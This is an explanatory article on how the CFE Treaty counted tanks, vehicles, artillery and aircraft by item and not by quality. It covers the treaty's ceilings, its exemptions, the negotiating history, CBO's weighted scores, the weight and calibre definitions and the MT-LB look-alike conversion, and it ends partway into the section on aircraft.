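# Counting equipment items regardless of quality under the CFE Treaty

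## What the CFE Treaty limited and how it counted

The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited the numbers of five kinds of weapon in Europe: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Every item counted as one towards the limit for its kind, so a T-55, a Soviet tank of the 1950s, counted the same as a T-80 of the 1980s.

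The treaty's *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, lists old and new equipment together. Its battle tanks include the T-34 of the Second World War as well as the T-72, the T-80, the American M-1 and the German Leopard 2. Its aircraft include the MiG-15, a jet of the Korean War, as well as the MiG-29 and MiG-31, and its artillery includes a Škoda howitzer with the model number 1914/1934. All versions of a listed type counted as that type, so a T-72 fitted with better sights still counted as one tank. When a wholly new tank entered service, its owner had to notify the other states, the parties would start to update the list within 60 days, and each new tank would then also count as one.

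The states also exchanged technical data. They gave the type, national name, main gun calibre and empty weight of each battle tank, but only the type and name of each combat aircraft. An analyst with a good reference book could have used the type names to assess each side's forces, but none of the treaty's ceilings depended on how modern the equipment was.

### Item counts and weighted counts

A limit of this kind is an item count, in which every piece of equipment in a category counts as one, whatever its age or performance. A weighted count would instead count each piece in proportion to a score for its performance. Suppose a state holds n₁ tanks of one model and n₂ of another, and its ceiling is C. An item count requires n₁ + n₂ ≤ C, while a weighted count with scores w₁ and w₂ for the two models requires w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ ≤ C.

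A ceiling of 1,000 on an item count allows a state 1,000 tanks in any mixture. If the ceiling applied instead to a weighted count, with invented scores of 1 for a T-80 and 0.4 for a T-55, the state could have 1,000 T-80s, 2,500 T-55s, or a mix of the two with the same total score. Replacing 1,000 T-55s with 1,000 T-80s would leave its item count at 1,000 but raise its weighted count from 400 to 1,000.

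The formulas also show that an item count is a weighted count in which every score equals 1. Choosing an item count therefore means treating a T-55 as worth exactly as much as a T-80 for the purposes of the limit.

### Two alliances and the land between the Atlantic and the Urals

The preamble, in the treaty text on the FAS site, says the signatories wanted a stable balance of conventional forces at lower levels than before and, as a high priority, to eliminate "the capability for launching surprise attack and for initiating large-scale offensive action". The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* describes the background as an overwhelming Soviet advantage in the quantity of conventional weapons and the fear that one alliance might mass its forces for a blitzkrieg. The stated aim was to limit what armies could do, and the treaty used counts of vehicles,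 guns and aircraft as a proxy for that.

The treaty divided its signatories into two groups. One was the Warsaw Pact, which consisted of Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union. The other was NATO, including the United States and Canada. Both groups had the same ceilings. A ceiling is the highest number of items in a category that a state or group may hold. Because the Warsaw Pact started with more weapons, it had to make larger cuts to meet them.

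Only equipment inside the area of application counted. This area covered the parties' land territory in Europe from the Atlantic Ocean to the Ural Mountains, including European islands from the Azores and the Canaries to Svalbard and Novaya Zemlya. In the Soviet Union, it included all territory west of the Ural River and the Caspian Sea. It excluded south-eastern Turkey. American tanks in Bavaria therefore counted towards the limits, while those in Texas and Soviet tanks in Siberia did not. The drafters saw some danger in this, and Article XIX lets a state withdraw if another party builds up its holdings outside the limits so far that they pose an obvious threat to the balance inside the area.

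### The ceilings

The tanks, vehicles, guns, aircraft and helicopters under these limits are known together as treaty-limited equipment. The ceilings were as follows.

| Category | Each group of states | Of these, in active units at most | Any single state | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 | 40,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
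| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 | 40,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no split | 5,150 | 13,600 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no split | 1,500 | 4,000 |

The single-state limit was meant to stop any one country from holding more than about a third of the equipment allowed in the area, and was clearly aimed at the Soviet Union. The exact share varied by equipment type. It was about 33 percent for tanks (13,300 of 40,000) and nearly 38 percent for aircraft (5,150 of 13,600).

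Within each group, the members divided the group's equipment allowance among themselves and notified the other side, so that every state had its own maximum level. A state could raise its level with 90 days' notice, but if the increase would take the group over a ceiling, another member had to lower its own level by the same amount. When the Soviet Union broke up, eight successor states divided its allowance. Russia's share was 6,400 tanks and Ukraine's was 4,080, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments in CFE* (2026).

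The treaty addressed readiness by dividing equipment between active units and storage. If a group filled its ceiling of 20,000 tanks, it had to keep at least 3,500 of them in designated storage sites, each behind a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates. Apart from a small allowance for maintenance, a state had to give 42 days' notice before removing tanks, which was long enough to give away preparations for a surprise attack. It then had to return them within another 42 days unless they were going to a factory for rebuilding. Stored tanks still counted towards the 20,000. The treaty also explicitly allowed states to replace stored equipment, so a state could swap an older tank for a newer model by giving notice of the exchange, without changing the totals.

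Regional sublimits restricted where equipment could be placed. The treaty defined four nested zones around Germany, with a higher limit for each larger zone. Each group could have 7,500 tanks in active units within the innermost zone, 10,300 within the second, 11,800 within the third and 16,500 within the whole area. A separate limit of 4,700 active tanks covered the northern and southern flanks, which included Norway, Greece, part of Turkey and the Soviet military districts around Leningrad and in the Caucasus. The zones applied only to ground equipment, not to aircraft and helicopters, which can cross a zone in minutes.

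The treaty made a coarse allowance for firepower in one category, armoured combat vehicles, by setting lower limits for the more heavily armed classes. Of the 30,000 vehicles allowed, no more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament combat vehicles, meaning those with a cannon or a large gun, and no more than 1,500 of these could be heavy armament combat vehicles. The rest of the 30,000 had to be personnel carriers, which usually have only a light weapon. Within each class, the oldest and newest models still counted the same.

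Treaty members ended up holding far less equipment than the ceilings allowed. According to the Arms Control Association, in January 2007 the 22 NATO members that belonged to the treaty held 61,281 pieces of treaty-limited equipment against a combined entitlement of 101,697, and Russia held 23,266 against 28,216. These totals count a howitzer and a fighter jet as one item each. NATO's entitlement exceeded 78,800, the sum of the five ceilings for one group of states, because former Warsaw Pact members had kept their entitlements when they joined NATO, while the treaty still assigned them to the eastern group.

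### What Article III left out of the count

Under Article III, every item in the area of application that meets one of the treaty's definitions counts, unless it falls under one of seven exceptions. The definitions use criteria such as weight and calibre.

The treaty does not count equipment still in manufacture, equipment that a state uses exclusively for research and development, or exhibits in historical collections. It also exempts equipment that a state has taken out of service and is waiting to dispose of. To guard against a loophole, the drafters limited each state to 250 such items, or one percent of its holdings if that was more, at no more than eight declared sites.

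Equipment awaiting export, or refurbishment for export, is also exempt. So is equipment crossing the area between two places outside it, provided it stays no more than seven days. The last exception covers some equipment held by internal security forces, such as those of an interior ministry. Their personnel carriers, other armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters do not count, but their tanks and artillery do. Under Article XII, infantry fighting vehicles beyond the first 1,000 in such forces also count.

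These exemptions applied only if the state was following its normal practices. If a state reported an unusually high number of exempt items in more than two annual data exchanges in a row, the others could ask it to explain why in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee in Vienna.

The exceptions all depend on an item's purpose, who holds it or where it is going. A T-55 tank is exempt if it is in a museum, but in a reserve regiment it counts as one full tank against the limit, even if its owner would expect little of it in a war.

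### From signature to suspension

Graef recounts in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact had both ceased to exist by the time the treaty entered into force in November 1992. The states had 40 months to reduce their equipment to the ceilings. According to an official American history on the FAS site, that period ran from July 1992, when the parties began to apply the treaty provisionally, to November 1995. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, says all the limits were binding from 17 November 1995. Estimates of the equipment destroyed under the treaty range from 50,000 to more than 70,000 pieces, depending on the years included. In November 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty, which would have replaced the ceilings for the two alliances with national and territorial ones but would still have counted by item. It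 never entered into force because only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its implementation of the original treaty on 12 December 2007, although the treaty has a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. In 2011 NATO's members stopped carrying out their obligations towards Russia. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty.

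By 2023, few people thought the ceilings still had much effect. *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) quotes a remark Graef made that May that the treaty's remaining value lay in the exchange of information and the inspections rather than in the ceilings.

Suspension is weaker than withdrawal, and the treaty has never formally ended. TRT World's *Belarus suspends participation in European military treaty* reported that Belarus suspended it by a decree of 24 May 2024. Ukraine began to follow only on 25 September 2026, when President Zelensky suspended a 1996 agreement on the flanks that had, among other things, capped Ukraine at 400 tanks in the Odesa region. On 28 September he sent parliament a bill to suspend the treaty itself. The Ukrainian commentator Вишневський (2026), in *Не минуло й трьох років. Чому Україна тільки зараз виходить із договору*, calls his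 country the last in Europe for which the treaty was still in force and finds it absurd that a state under invasion went on limiting itself. He may be right about the law, but he overstates the practical burden. According to Graef, Ukraine had effectively stopped implementing the treaty in February 2022, and Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha, in Ukrinform's *ウクライナは防衛能力の制限を受け入れない＝シビハ宇外相* (2026), says it had not constrained Ukraine's defence at all. On 3 October 2026 Sybiha was still waiting for parliament to vote.

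## Why the negotiators counted items and not quality

When the CFE talks opened in Vienna in March 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact could have limited soldiers, divisions, individual pieces of equipment or a score for fighting power. The choice mattered because the size of the Pact's lead depended on which of these was counted. *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (Lussier 1990), a paper for the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), gives the following totals for the area between the Atlantic and the Urals, based mostly on NATO and American estimates.

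| Unit | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Pact to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 2,214,000 | 3,090,000 | 1.4 |
| Divisions | 103 | 224⅓ | 2.2 |
| Tanks | 23,000 | 59,800 | 2.6 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 34,025 | 74,000 | 2.2 |
| Artillery pieces | 17,700 | 46,270 | 2.6 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,700 | 10,400 | 1.8 |
| Helicopters | 2,235 | 3,500 | 1.6 |

To match NATO's numbers, the Warsaw Pact would have had to cut 28 percent of its soldiers but 62 percent of its tanks.

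### What each unit would have required

The previous talks tried to limit each side to 900,000 troops in central Europe. They failed after more than 12 years, largely because the two sides could not agree how many troops the Pact had there. Bowman (1985), in *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, argued that manpower was not the main cause of instability, and the Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* called troop ceilings unverifiable. NATO still proposed a limit on American and Soviet troops in the new talks, but the parties dropped the proposal before signing the treaty.

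A limit on divisions would have required an agreed definition of a division. Most Pact divisions had fewer soldiers than NATO's. In 1988, 52 of the 121 divisions that the Pact could have used in a war in central Europe were not ready for combat in peacetime. The Pact also planned to remove tanks from the divisions it kept. Inspectors would have had to check the staffing and equipment of each unit. A state could also have met its limit by merging two divisions into one.

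Western analysts already had a unit that allowed for quality, the armoured division equivalent (ADE), which expresses any ground force as a multiple of one standard American armoured division. To use it in a treaty, the parties would have had to agree on a score for every model of weapon on both sides, and on how to weigh a howitzer against a tank. Inspectors would then have had to tell versions of the same model apart. The American M60A3 tank, for example, was an M60A1 with better fire control and a better power train. The US Army scored it 11 percent higher, but an inspector would have had trouble telling the two apart by sight.

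Because the treaty counted each item equally, regardless of quality, the parties needed only a definition and a number for each category, and inspectors needed only to count the items at a declared site.

### The "keep it simple" principle

Jenonne Walker, a State Department official, chaired the interagency working group that developed the American position until February 1990. She explained the reasoning in a letter to Senator Joseph Biden, which the Senate printed in its 1991 record on ratification. She wrote that after decades of worry about Soviet numbers, the Pact was offering parity at slightly below NATO's level. The allies did not want to lose that offer by overloading what they took to be the first of several agreements, and they often invoked the "KISS" principle ("Keep It Simple, Stupid"). They chose tanks as the most important weapon for taking ground, armoured combat vehicles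 as the closest substitute for tanks, and artillery as the third main component of ground combat power.

In early 1989 the Warsaw Pact published its own figures for the weapons of both alliances. According to Walker, they were very close to NATO's, and the differences seemed to come from what each side included rather than from an attempt to mislead. Western officials concluded that the Soviets were serious and that the two sides could negotiate cuts without first agreeing on starting figures, a requirement that had made the earlier talks fail. The remaining disputes were over definitions and counting rules.

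The Soviet Union wanted to leave out its air-defence fighters, and NATO at first preferred to leave out all aircraft, partly to avoid that argument. NATO added aircraft to its proposal only after a speech by President Bush in May 1989. Its figure of 10,400 Pact aircraft included about 1,800 interceptors, for which NATO had no equivalent, and about 2,200 trainers. NATO's own total included roughly 1,000 trainers. Without the trainers and interceptors, the Pact's lead falls from 1.8:1 to about 1.4:1.

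Another dispute held up ratification. The Soviet Union claimed that the treaty did not cover the tanks, vehicles and guns of its naval units, about 3,500 items, but none of the other 21 signatories agreed. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), the Soviet Union settled the dispute on 14 June 1991 by promising to cut its forces in Europe by the same number of items, on top of the cuts it had already accepted.

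Once the parties had a definition, they could bargain over a single number. NATO proposed 16,500 artillery pieces a side and the Pact 20,000, and the treaty set the limit at 20,000. Verification could also be modest. Walker says nobody ever imagined counting every tank in the European Soviet Union. The aim was to detect cheating on a militarily significant scale early enough to respond.

### The RAND study and equal ceilings

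The negotiators also needed a rule for setting the numbers. In *Analysis and the CFE Treaty*, a paper for the same Senate record, Davis (1991) credits part of NATO's answer to RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US Defense Department. Davis managed research on defence planning there. In 1987 his colleagues James Thomson, a RAND vice president, and Nanette Gantz published a study of what NATO should want from new talks. Thomson was also pressing the case in public. In *A Countdown for Conventional Arms Control*, Blackwill and Thomson (1987) complained that only the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had so far been making proposals.

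The RAND group judged proposals by their effect on military stability, meaning the defender's chances of holding its territory even in a bad case. Thomson's team concluded that stability required highly unequal cuts and that NATO should insist on equal ceilings for the remaining forces. If both alliances had cut their tanks by a third, the Pact would have kept its lead of 2.6 to 1. Under NATO's proposal of 20,000 tanks each, the Pact would have had to eliminate 39,800 and NATO 3,000.

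Many supporters of arms control disliked the study because they feared that such a tough position would doom the talks. NATO's ministers adopted equal ceilings anyway, and Davis says people generally agreed that the analysis played a significant role. But Davis was writing about his own institute, and Walker reports that the Pact itself had proposed parity well before the talks began.

### What the planners knew the count left out

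Supporters of equal ceilings did not think equal numbers meant equal strength. In a 1990 paper, Davis warned that "many wars have been fought at parity, and the defender has often lost." Two years earlier he had told Congress that the outcome of a war depended on scores of factors, including warning time, mobilisation, strategy and the quality of leaders and troops. Lussier cites similar doubts from NATO's supreme commander, General Galvin, who in March 1990 was not sure his conventional forces could hold off an invader with equal numbers.

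The negotiators also expected states to keep their best weapons. When Lussier modelled the cuts in aircraft, she removed the oldest or least capable types first. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that NATO's members could pass newer equipment to one another so that "only the oldest armaments in each category need be destroyed", and listed this among the treaty's useful features. The committee expected inspections and exchanges of information to show how fast each state was modernising and how ready its forces were, but it did not expect the ceilings to control modernisation.

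### How CBO scored quality

For ground forces, Lussier used a US Army method that gives each model of weapon an index comparing it with others of its kind in firepower, mobility and ability to survive an attack. The M60A1 tank is the norm at 1.00, and the M1A1, then the newest American tank, scores 1.34. The method also gives each category of weapon a weight for its contribution to the unit's mission. For defensive operations in Europe, that weight is 94 for tanks and about 4 for rifles.

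If a division holds nᵢ weapons of model i, the index of that model is wᵢ and the weight of its category c is W꜀, the score of the division is:

Score = Σ꜀ W꜀ × (Σᵢ wᵢ × nᵢ)

The inner sum adds up the models within a category, and the outer sum adds up the categories. Lussier works through the example of a division that has 150 M60A3 tanks at 1.11 and 150 M1 tanks at 1.31. Together they come to 363, which is multiplied by 94 to give 34,122 points. The rest of the division is calculated the same way.

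| Weapons | Sum of number × index | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Anti-tank weapons | 344 | 73 | 25,112 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 71 | 16,188 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Small arms | 2,522 | 4 | 10,088 |
| Artillery | 96 | 99 | 9,504 |
| Attack helicopters | 53 | 109 | 5,777 |
| Mortars | 94 | 55 | 5,170 |
| Air-defence weapons | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
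| Whole division | | | 122,305 |

A standard American armoured division scores 130,458, so this one is worth 0.94 ADEs. CBO converted every division on both sides in this way, added up the ADEs and divided the Pact's total by NATO's.

In the same example, having 300 M1A1s instead of 300 M60A1s would raise the score of the division's tanks from 28,200 to 37,788, a difference of about 0.07 of a standard division. An item count would show 300 tanks in both cases and miss this difference, but the difference is small if the Army's indices were right. Nearly a third of the division's score comes from weapons that the treaty did not limit, mainly anti-tank missiles and small arms.

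The indices and weights came from a 1979 Army study. The indices were based on technical assessments, but the weights were subjective, usually the pooled opinions of military experts. The method also treats the 500th tank as being as useful as the first, and it leaves out training, supply, maintenance, terrain and tactics. Lussier did not think it could predict who would win a war.

For aircraft, CBO used a model that a contractor had built for the Pentagon. The model scores each aircraft against the F-4B, an American fighter, on payload, range, manoeuvrability and speed. It then adjusts the score for electronics, weapons, survivability and the number of flights the aircraft can make, and lowers it for each year in service.

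### What the scores showed

In early 1991, CBO repeated the exercise for the signed treaty in a memorandum called *Budgetary and Military Consequences of the CFE Treaty*. The memorandum appears in the Senate record after a statement by James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator. In CBO's table, the ground ratios cover central Europe after 90 days of mobilisation, while the air ratios cover the whole area from the Atlantic to the Urals, including reinforcements.

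| Stage | Forces compared | Ground | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Pact to NATO | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| After the Pact's own cuts and German unification | Pact to NATO | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| After the Pact's dissolution | Soviet Union to NATO | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| After the treaty | Soviet Union to NATO | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A ground ratio of 0.6 means NATO would lead the Soviet Union by about 1.7 to 1. The balance in central Europe therefore went from 1.5 to 1 for the Pact to 1.7 to 1 for NATO.

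This shift came from changes in the number of weapons on each side, not from the better quality of NATO's. The Pact's ratio had already fallen by a third before any cuts under the treaty, because the Pact made cuts of its own and the Soviet Union then lost its allies. The treaty required the Pact to destroy 13,191 tanks and NATO 3,615, not counting those NATO had inherited from East Germany. It left the Soviet Union with 13,150 tanks against 20,000 for all of NATO, a NATO advantage of 1.5 to 1 by simple counting. American reinforcements from across the Atlantic, which no ceiling covered, raised NATO's score further.

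Lussier's figures for aircraft in Europe before reinforcements arrive come closest to a clean comparison of count and score. The Pact led by 1.8 to 1 by count and 1.6 to 1 by score, so the average NATO aircraft scored about an eighth more than the average Pact one. Using scores instead of counts changes the ratio less than leaving out the trainers and interceptors does.

Lussier also scored NATO's original proposal, assuming that the whole Pact would fight together. With equal ceilings, the ground forces in central Europe were about equal, while NATO led by 1.4 to 1 in the air. These figures also depend on reinforcements, but they suggest that the item count approximated fighting power better on the ground than in the air.

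### Whether the parties could have agreed on a weighted count

The CFE talks succeeded where earlier talks on soldiers had failed because, in 1989, the two sides had nearly the same figures and Gorbachev accepted much larger cuts on his own side. A simple unit was not enough by itself, since soldiers are as simple a unit as tanks. A weighted count would have put the agreement at risk because the parties would have had to agree on scores as well as numbers.

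The negotiators had no obvious set of quality scores to use. The American weights were the opinions of American experts, and by 1990 the Pentagon's newer assessments either used other methods or were classified. A Soviet delegation would have had to accept an old American judgement of its tanks or offer its own scores, which the Americans could not have checked without learning how well Soviet tanks worked. The negotiators would also have had to choose between weights for attack and weights for defence, because the US Army's method had both.

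Even Western analysts disagreed with one another. Davis recalls that most assessments in the mid-1980s gave the Pact a lead of more than 2 to 1 in ADEs, while CBO put it at 1.6 to 1 for 1988 and at 1.5 to 1 in its update. Other scholars, including John Mearsheimer and Barry Posen, were more optimistic still, though they used established methods with different assumptions and data. *Conventional forces in Europe*, a doctoral thesis from RAND's graduate school, describes the debate as somewhat confused, with many different techniques in use. Analysts can work with a range from 1.5 to more than 2, but a treaty has to specify exactly how many weapons each state must destroy.

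NATO also stood to gain from the item count. If its aircraft were an eighth better on average, giving both sides the same total quality score would have allowed the Pact about 7,650 aircraft to NATO's 6,800. The Pact would also have been allowed more items in any other category where NATO had the better models. Foster (1975) had already asked in *Is There a Case for Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments?* whether limits on quality would serve the United States or whether advances in quality worked in its favour. By 1989 NATO was relying on quality to make up for numbers, so it had little reason to propose a rule that counted better equipment more heavily.

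Timing also made a weighted count harder to negotiate. Walker thought that Soviet willingness to accept large cuts peaked in 1989 and 1990 and that hardliners were growing unhappy with the talks. The parties took seven months after signing to settle whether tanks in naval units counted. A list of scores would have given them grounds for a similar dispute over every model, and for another each time a state introduced or upgraded one.

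The parties did agree on lower limits for the more heavily armed classes of armoured combat vehicle, which they defined by features that an inspector can measure. They might have been able to do the same for tanks, with two or three bands based on gun calibre and weight, which states had to report anyway. This cruder scheme would have separated some old tanks from new ones without a debate over expert opinion. It would not have reflected improvements to fire control or engines, so an M60A3 would still have counted the same as an M60A1.

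## Weight and calibre lines that decided what counted as a tank

Article II of the CFE Treaty defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 mm calibre that can turn through a full circle. New wheeled vehicles also count if they meet all the other criteria. The article sets similar thresholds for the other categories of equipment.

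| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Battle tank | Tracks; at least 16.5 tonnes unladen; gun of at least 75 mm with 360-degree traverse. Wheeled vehicles entering service count if they meet the other criteria |
| Heavy armament combat vehicle | At least 6 tonnes unladen; direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm; not in any other class of armoured vehicle |
| Infantry fighting vehicle | Carries an infantry squad, which can normally fire from inside; cannon of at least 20 mm |
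| Armoured personnel carrier | Carries an infantry squad; as a rule, a weapon of less than 20 mm |
| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of at least 100 mm, mainly for indirect fire, meaning fire at targets the crew need not see |
| Combat aircraft | Fixed-wing or swing-wing aircraft with weapons to engage targets, and versions of them for tasks such as reconnaissance; not primary trainers |
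| Attack helicopter | Guided weapons against armour, ground targets or aircraft, with an integrated fire control and aiming system |

Unladen weight excluded fuel, ammunition, crew, tools and spare parts, so an owner could not get a tank under the weight line by emptying it. It also excluded removable reactive armour, the explosive blocks that crews attach to a hull to disrupt incoming warheads, so adding these blocks to a light vehicle did not turn it into a tank.

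For vehicles that carry an infantry squad, the 20 mm calibre threshold determines the class, regardless of weight. A vehicle that doesn't carry a squad counts only if it has a gun of at least 75 mm. The treaty's lists therefore include Britain's Scorpion, a light reconnaissance vehicle with a 76 mm gun, but not the closely related Scimitar, which has a 30 mm cannon.

Article II also describes a tank in words, as a vehicle with heavy firepower, high cross-country mobility and a high level of protection. According to the State Department analysis sent to the Senate with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), this description takes precedence over the figures. Its example is a future vehicle that does a tank's job with a gun smaller than 75 mm but more capable. The Joint Consultative Group could change the figures to cover such a vehicle, but it decides by consensus, so the state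 that built the vehicle could block the change.

### How the parties arrived at 16.5 tonnes

NATO's opening proposals covered "main battle tanks". When a British MP asked for the definition in May 1989, the minister simply referred him to a document NATO had published the previous November (Hansard, 1989).

By early 1990 the two sides were arguing about lighter vehicles. Houser's *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), a study for the US Department of Energy, reports that the Warsaw Pact wanted every tracked or wheeled combat vehicle of at least 13 tonnes to count as a tank. In a text of 8 February 1990, NATO accepted 13 tonnes for tracked vehicles but proposed 20 tonnes for wheeled ones. A British minister said in Hansard's *NATO arms definitions* that NATO had lowered its weight limit to cover more vehicles and meet the Pact's concerns.

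| Text | Tracked vehicles | Wheeled vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact position, early 1990 | 13 tonnes | 13 tonnes |
| NATO text, February 1990 | 13 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Treaty, November 1990 | 16.5 tonnes | 16.5 tonnes, new vehicles only |

Houser says the figure for wheeled vehicles was higher because the West wanted to let France and Italy build them without having to destroy tanks to make room. The final figure of 16.5 tonnes is halfway between 13 and 20, so it may have been a compromise, though the American analysis gives no reason for it. The change helped owners of light tracked tanks, since a 15-tonne vehicle would have counted as a tank under the February text but did not under the treaty. However, new wheeled vehicles of, say, 18 tonnes now counted as tanks when they would not have before.

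The parties wrote the clause on wheeled vehicles with the Centauro in mind. Italy was developing this wheeled vehicle, which had a large gun, and the parties had agreed that it would count as a tank once it entered Italian service, according to the White House analysis. The clause applied to new vehicles, so France's wheeled AMX-10RC, which was already in service, was listed as a heavy armament combat vehicle.

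A vehicle just below the tank line still counted as an armoured combat vehicle. The Pact feared that NATO would build large numbers of well-armed vehicles in this class, so NATO offered to cap it. Houser says NATO offered a limit of 3,000 and had 2,000 such vehicles at the time, while the minister in Hansard put the offer at 1,500, which became the treaty's limit. The cap made the exact weight line less important, because an alliance that designed vehicles to weigh 16 tonnes could have only 1,500 of them on top of its 20,000 tanks.

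### The lists of models

The Protocol on Existing Types had already applied the definitions to the equipment in service in 1990, so inspectors did not have to weigh a T-72 to know that it was a tank. Every version of a listed model counted, a principle that the State Department analysis calls the "type rule" under the heading *Article XXII*. The rule kept the lists short, with a single entry for the American M-60 covering the M-60A1 and the M-60A3.

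The type rule could also disadvantage an owner. The protocol exempted the command-post version of the Soviet BTR-40 personnel carrier, but every other BTR-40 counted, even one that could no longer serve as a personnel carrier.

*Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, part of an official American history of the inspections, counts 24 types of tank in the protocol's lists, along with 55 of combat aircraft, 17 of attack helicopter, more than 50 of armoured combat vehicle and more than 100 of artillery. There are only 21 tank models, because the T-54, T-55 and T-72 are listed twice. The protocol has an unlabelled column for each group of states, and these three models appear in both because West Germany had acquired East Germany's tanks at unification. The parties could add new models later without ratifying an amendment.

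### Unequal vehicles in one category and similar ones in two

The table below shows where the lists on the FAS site place eight vehicles and which part of the definitions explains the result.

| Vehicle | Description | Category | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-34 | Soviet tank of the Second World War | Battle tank | Weight, tracks and turret gun |
| M1A1 (under M-1) | American tank of the 1980s | Battle tank | Weight, tracks and turret gun |
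| NM-116 | Norwegian rebuild of the M-24 with a larger gun | Battle tank | At least 16.5 tonnes |
| M-24 | American light tank of the Second World War | Heavy armament combat vehicle | Below 16.5 tonnes |
| ISU-152 | Soviet assault gun of the Second World War | Heavy armament combat vehicle | Gun cannot turn through a full circle |
| BMP-1 | Soviet troop carrier with a 73 mm gun | Infantry fighting vehicle | Carries a squad; gun of at least 20 mm |
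| MT-LB | Soviet artillery tractor and troop carrier | Personnel carrier, or look-alike after conversion | Seats for a squad |
| M125 | American M113 carrier with an 81 mm mortar | Look-alike, with no limit | No squad; mortar below 100 mm |

An M1A1 weighs nearly twice as much as a T-34 and has a far more powerful gun. The difference within the heavy armament class is even greater. The ISU-152 weighs about 46 tonnes, more than a T-55, but its 152 mm gun sits in the front of the hull instead of in a turret, so it shares the class with the 8-tonne Scorpion. In the equally mixed artillery list, a towed 105 mm howitzer such as the American M101 counts the same as the Smerch, a Soviet launcher that fires a salvo of 300 mm rockets.

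The M-24 light tank and the NM-116, a rebuilt M-24, are a much closer pair. Both have tracks and a turret gun of at least 75 mm, so only their weight can put them in different categories. If the lists follow the definitions, as the State Department says they do, the 16.5-tonne line separates the two. The French AMX-13 and the Soviet PT-76, an amphibious tank, are on the same side of that line as the M-24, although armies called all three light tanks.

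The M113, an American troop carrier, counted differently depending on its equipment. With seats for a squad and a machine gun, it counted as a personnel carrier and fell under the limits. If it had a 107 mm mortar, the mortar counted as artillery. With an 81 mm mortar or TOW anti-tank missiles, it did not count towards any ceiling, even though the missiles could destroy tanks from long range.

### Look-alikes and the conversion of the MT-LB

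The treaty's term for an uncounted vehicle of this kind is "look-alike". It shares the chassis and appearance of a personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle, but it has no gun of 20 mm or more and no room for an infantry squad. Many look-alikes are command posts, radio vehicles or repair vehicles. States had to report them, but no ceiling applied to them. *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* counts 21 kinds on the M113 chassis alone. Armoured ambulances were exempt even from reporting, in deference to the Geneva Convention.

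The best-documented use of the look-alike category to take vehicles out of the count is the Soviet conversion of the MT-LB. The Soviet Union had 10,200 of these vehicles and insisted during the talks that the treaty should not cover them. It used them to carry troops over snow and ice in the far north, but elsewhere most of them towed anti-tank guns. NATO accepted a compromise, which *Article XXII* describes. An MT-LB would become a look-alike if its owner removed the squad's seats on the left side and welded ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. States did not have to do this work at the sites where they destroyed other equipment under inspection.

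By the day the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union reported that only 1,300 of its MT-LBs remained unconverted, so the other 8,900 did not count. Those 8,900 equalled almost 30 percent of the 30,000 armoured combat vehicles allowed to the whole eastern group. The group declared 42,949 such vehicles and had to eliminate 12,949. If the converted MT-LBs had counted, it would have had to eliminate 21,849.

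Whether this was evasion depends on what the vehicles were for. If most had always been tractors, the conversion removed troop seats that the Soviet army rarely used, and counting them as personnel carriers would have overstated its ability to move infantry under armour. The State Department also judged that the conversion removed the space for troops as effectively as the changes to many of NATO's own look-alikes. But the tractors kept their engines and armour and were still useful in war, so the compromise preserved a large fleet that the Soviet Union would otherwise have had to cut or fit under its ceiling.

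The guns they towed did not count either. The Soviet 100 mm anti-tank gun met the calibre line for artillery and could deliver indirect fire, but only inaccurately, and the negotiators agreed to leave it out. The BS-3, an older Soviet field gun of the same calibre, is on the artillery list. The parties did add a clause under which any new large-calibre direct-fire weapon with an effective secondary ability to deliver indirect fire will count as artillery.

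### Aircraft and helicopters

Weight and calibre are of little use for classifying aircraft, so the parties needed another test. NATO wanted to count any aircraft that could fly and deliver munitions. The Pact wanted to define combat aircraft by mission, which would have excluded interceptors and combat aircraft used for training. NATO's negotiators feared that a mission test would create what *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* calls a "legal hiding place".

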